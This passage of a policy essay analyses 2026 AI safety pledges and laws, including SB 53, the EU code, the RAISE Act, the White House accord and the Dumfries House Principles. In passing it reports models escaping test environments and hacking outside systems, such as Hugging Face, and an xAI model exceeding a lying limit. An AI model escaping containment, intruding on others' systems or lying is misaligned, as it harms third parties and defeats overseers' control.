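Companies can also hold back a release while they continue to develop and use the model themselves. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were hard to contain or control in tests. Withholding such models protects the public from misuse. It does much less to reduce the danger that a model will escape control, and the Seoul promise covered development as well as deployment.

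### Calls to slow down together

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause too. But the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies would pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on identical and verifiable terms. The companies did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

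Conditions like these make sense if stopping alone is self-defeating, as in the two-company game. But a company gives up almost nothing by supporting a pause that binds nobody until everyone joins, so its support is little evidence of what it would do. That support would be more convincing if the company let competitors' inspectors check its largest training runs, or published which test results would make it stop.

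*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. By November Amodei had concluded that a promise by one company was not enough, and he was asking for legislation that would apply to every frontier company.

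## Do voluntary commitments lead to binding rules or delay them?

By the time Amodei asked for legislation, California and the European Union had turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Pledges can evidently give lawmakers a draft to work from, but they can also give politicians a reason not to legislate. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed new safety commitments at the White House, and a senator blocked an AI safety bill the same day.

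### From promises to laws

California's SB 53 follows the Seoul commitments closely. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, explain how they set their danger thresholds, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their tests, all subjects that the Seoul commitments covered.

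California also kept some of Seoul's exceptions but tightened them. The Seoul signatories could change their approach if they published their reasons, and SB 53 requires companies to publish theirs within 30 days. The signatories could also withhold sensitive information. SB 53 still lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

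In the law's findings, legislators acknowledged that major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily, but wrote that not all of them were reporting consistently enough. METR and the first companies to write frameworks deserve much of the credit for that adoption, though, not the summit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, already required written safety protocols when Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, but Newsom vetoed it. Without the summit, California would probably still have passed a law about safety frameworks, but legislators would have had fewer examples to cite.

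The case that the Seoul summit led to binding rules is even weaker in Europe. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. The Act's duties for the most powerful models, such as testing them, reducing severe risks and reporting serious incidents, can't have come from promises companies made at the summit.

But the Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted over the following year with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The code's safety chapter is much more like the Seoul commitments. A company that signs it agrees to write a framework, divide risks into measurable tiers, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable under its own criteria. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets the Act's binding duties. Meta refused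 to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to closely match California's SB 53.

A company that has promised to do something can't easily tell legislators that it is unworkable, but it can argue that its promises make a law unnecessary. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 without that general exemption. California still took 16 months after the Seoul commitments to enact the law, whereas the NIH adopted the Asilomar conference's advice within a day because it already controlled the research funding.

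### What the laws added and what they left out

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Goes to the regulator, with a public summary where needed | Public | Public |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
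| Whistleblowers | Protected under a general EU directive | New protection for staff who work on severe risks | No new protection |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Must stop if risks are unacceptable | Yes, under the code, by the company's own criteria | No | No |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties began in August 2025 and fines became possible in August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

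Incident reporting is SB 53's largest addition to the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories had promised to describe their plans but not to report when those plans failed. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Outsiders otherwise know very little about those risks.

The most important change to the promises is that California can use SB 53 to fine a company for breaking its own framework. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the Seoul commitments, the argument over the framework's wording could not have gone to court, but California's attorney general can sue over an alleged breach of SB 53.

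California's fines are small for the largest companies. A $1 million fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, while the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. In the earlier two-company game, a penalty changes behaviour only if it outweighs the gain from breaking the promise, and a few days' head start on a rival could easily be worth more than $1 million. California's law probably relies more on embarrassment and on the risk that other people suing the company could use a finding against it as evidence.

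American lawmakers also left out the promise that would have restricted the companies most. California's SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would both have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the amendments agreed with Hochul removed the ban from the RAISE Act. A company covered by the laws that both states eventually enacted must publish any rules it has for stopping, but neither law requires it to have such rules.

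The laws also do little about the signatories that ignored their Seoul commitments. SB 53 probably applies to none of the six that had still published no framework, because they are too small or use too little computing power, though the EU's rules do cover Mistral.

### Did companies rewrite their frameworks for the law?

The Future of Life Institute linked recent updates to the approaching legal deadlines, and some of the dates support this. Anthropic published its separate legal document in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect. The law led Anthropic to write down how it would handle cyberattacks, which its own voluntary commitment had left out. xAI's case is less clear, because it finished its framework in August 2025, which was the month the EU's duties began but also six months after the Seoul deadline.

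The law can also make companies more cautious about what they promise. If California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to remove any commitment it might not keep. Signatories of the EU's disinformation code cut their commitments shortly before auditors were due to check them. Google DeepMind removed the last mention of a pause from its framework in September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53.

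Competition explains the changes at least as well as SB 53 does, though the timing is suggestive. OpenAI added its exception for careless competitors in April 2025, before SB 53 contained any rule about frameworks. Anthropic keeps its legal document separate from its voluntary policy, so fear of a Californian fine also poorly explains its retreat in February 2026. The rule may have more effect in future, because lawyers now have a reason to read every draft.

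### The White House accord

At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump met technology executives over lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026, and six companies signed voluntary commitments. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatures: Sundar Pichai for Google's parent company, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Trump. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but Amazon did not sign.

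News organisations gave the commitments two names, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly one document. The six companies, the date and the four main points are the same, and so is a remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Tom's Hardware took its images of the Joint Commitment from Trump's Truth Social account, which is also where Trump published the accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, for which it is Trump's preferred name.)

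Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
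3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The line about hacking is a response to recent incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which their models got out of test environments and reached other people's systems.

The accord goes further than the Seoul commitments. Three of its four layers concern who checks the work, which Stelling and colleagues had found to be a weakness in the companies' frameworks. But the accord sets no danger thresholds and doesn't require a company to stop if it crosses one. The reports go to the company's own board, and no layer requires the company to publish them.

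The commitments also carry no penalties. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing them, though Trump called them "morally binding". Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse AI. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which is the most obvious federal agency to enforce a pledge because it can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

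### Did the accord replace a law?

Earlier that day Mark Warner, the Democratic senator who had pressed companies about the Munich accord, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created a safety board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security.

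Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. One objection shows very little about how the Senate would have voted, and Warner can hardly have expected an unnumbered bill to pass this way. He was probably trying to put his opponents on record.

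The order of events doesn't support the view that the companies' pledge killed the bill, even though the dates coincide. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported on 16 September that the window for passing a law before the November elections was "essentially shut". Their follow-up, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), appeared on the morning of the 29th, before anyone had signed the pledge. The pledge was also not among Cruz's reported objections to the bill. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, wanted a role for "independent judges", and wanted any federal standards to deal with the growing number of differing state laws.

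*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump had opposed federal legislation before the meeting and that the administration preferred working with companies to regulating them, a policy the vice president praised that day. Similarly, American officials launched voluntary climate programmes in the 1990s after an energy tax had failed. In both cases, a voluntary programme filled a gap that Congress had already left.

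A pledge can still help keep such a gap open. When reporters asked House Speaker Mike Johnson about legislation after the lunch, he promised only that lawmakers would continue to assess the subject, and he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of review. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts this with Amodei, who told reporters that the same accord was only "a start".

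Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, described how the accord could become a draft for legislation. He suggested that lawmakers find out which "self-imposed regs" the industry could operate within, perhaps with certification, and learn from them. California did something like this with safety frameworks. Tillis's plan would also start from what the companies find comfortable. American lawmakers have already dropped the promise to stop from two state bills.

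A federal law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but that their draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress kept the override and weakened the other provisions, the law could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act while requiring very little in their place.

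### The first deadlines

Unlike with the Seoul commitments, a government followed up on the accord within weeks. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies are to have internal safety teams and arrangements with outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent committees to review compliance by 31 January 2027. LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these deadlines.

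The six companies will probably meet these deadlines, because missing a public date set by the White House would be embarrassing and they can easily afford an auditor. But several of them already have safety teams and use outside testers, so they may meet the December deadline by giving existing staff a new title. Oddly, the auditors are also due a month before the controls they are supposed to assess, so for that month they can examine only the controls a company already has.

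The compulsory audits of management systems in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no detectable effect on emissions. To do better, auditors of AI companies would need to test whether the controls work, for example by trying to get a model out of its test environment, and somebody outside the company would need to see the results.

The companies may also be thinking about Congress. The Democrats won control in the November elections, and the new Congress meets in January, between the two deadlines. If companies act voluntarily to reduce the threat of a law, as some economists expect, they would most want to show progress then. But the end of the year is also a common time for a deadline. The controls should be more informative than the dates. If the controls only repeat what the six companies already do, legislators will gain little by copying them.

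### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain produced its own pledge that week, the ten Dumfries House Principles. In the autumn King Charles III had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. Two months of negotiation followed, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that signed.

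LaCasse describes a document about keeping AI "human-centred". Under its principles, developers are to make their models "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control and protect the environment. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. It is unclear whether any of these principles are binding on developers.

A foundation that organises conversations has no power over Google or OpenAI, so this is an unusually clear example of a forum without decision-making power producing a pledge. None of the terms LaCasse describes includes a test, a threshold or a date. They resemble the 2017 Asilomar AI principles, which researchers could sign without changing any of their projects. Charles praised the participants' willingness to listen despite robust debate and occasional disagreement. That praise may be sincere, and rival executives could well trust each other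 a little more after two months of talks.

The vagueness also makes these commitments less useful to legislators. California could copy the Seoul commitments because they described a specific document for companies to produce. A member of Parliament who wanted to turn "honest by design" into law would have to decide what counts as dishonesty in a model, how to measure it and how much to allow. xAI at least answered those questions when it set a limit on how often a model could lie, though it then released a model that exceeded the limit.

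The principles could still matter if someone builds on them. Days before the signing, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for global cooperation on AI and warned that AI tools could escape human control. The principles don't oblige his government to propose rules, but if it does, ministers can point out that several of the largest developers have already accepted the aims.

### Who should write the rules?

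Supporters of self-regulation argue that the companies know their models best. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. When asked why the executives deserved trust, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson argued more convincingly that technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, so a detailed law passed today might be out of date within a year. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but acknowledged that it left questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

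SB 53 shows a way around much of the problem of laws going out of date. It leaves each company to write its own safety rules and revise them as the technology changes, then holds the company to whatever it has published. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to let them help design the tests, but not to let them decide whether they passed.

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, questioned whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share value. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Some Republicans also support mandatory rules. On the day of the accord, Senator Josh Hawley called for compulsory testing of models before release.

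Several company leaders say they also want a law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to give them one. In his November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. OpenAI published its own proposals around the same time. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates then asked Congress in an open letter for a separate AI regulator and mandatory safety disclosures.

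A company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. Its position on bills that might pass is better evidence of whether it wants binding rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, although the law mostly required things Anthropic already did. OpenAI's request for an exemption suggests it was less eager for that law.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable, because a rule that slows every company down helps whichever is ahead, and because a start-up may not be able to afford the audits and reports that a company with hundreds of safety staff can.

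Whether a law favours large companies over start-ups depends partly on how it is written. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, so it places little burden on start-ups. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a rule that would burden the leading companies most. His plan might still favour Anthropic in other ways, so legislators should ask Anthropic's smaller competitors about the details.

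The same suspicion applies to the accord, which Sacks welcomed. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and six of the industry's most powerful companies will attend. If capture means that an industry writes its own rules, the accord is a much clearer example than a law that legislators can amend and courts can interpret.

Courts may decide some of this without a new law. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The plaintiffs rely on a Californian computer fraud law and cite SB 53 to argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. Judges often look at an industry's own standards when deciding whether a company was careless. If one of the six suffers a serious accident after January, the victims' lawyers will ask whether it had the safety team, auditor and board committee it promised.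 The accord could then cost the company more than any fine under SB 53.
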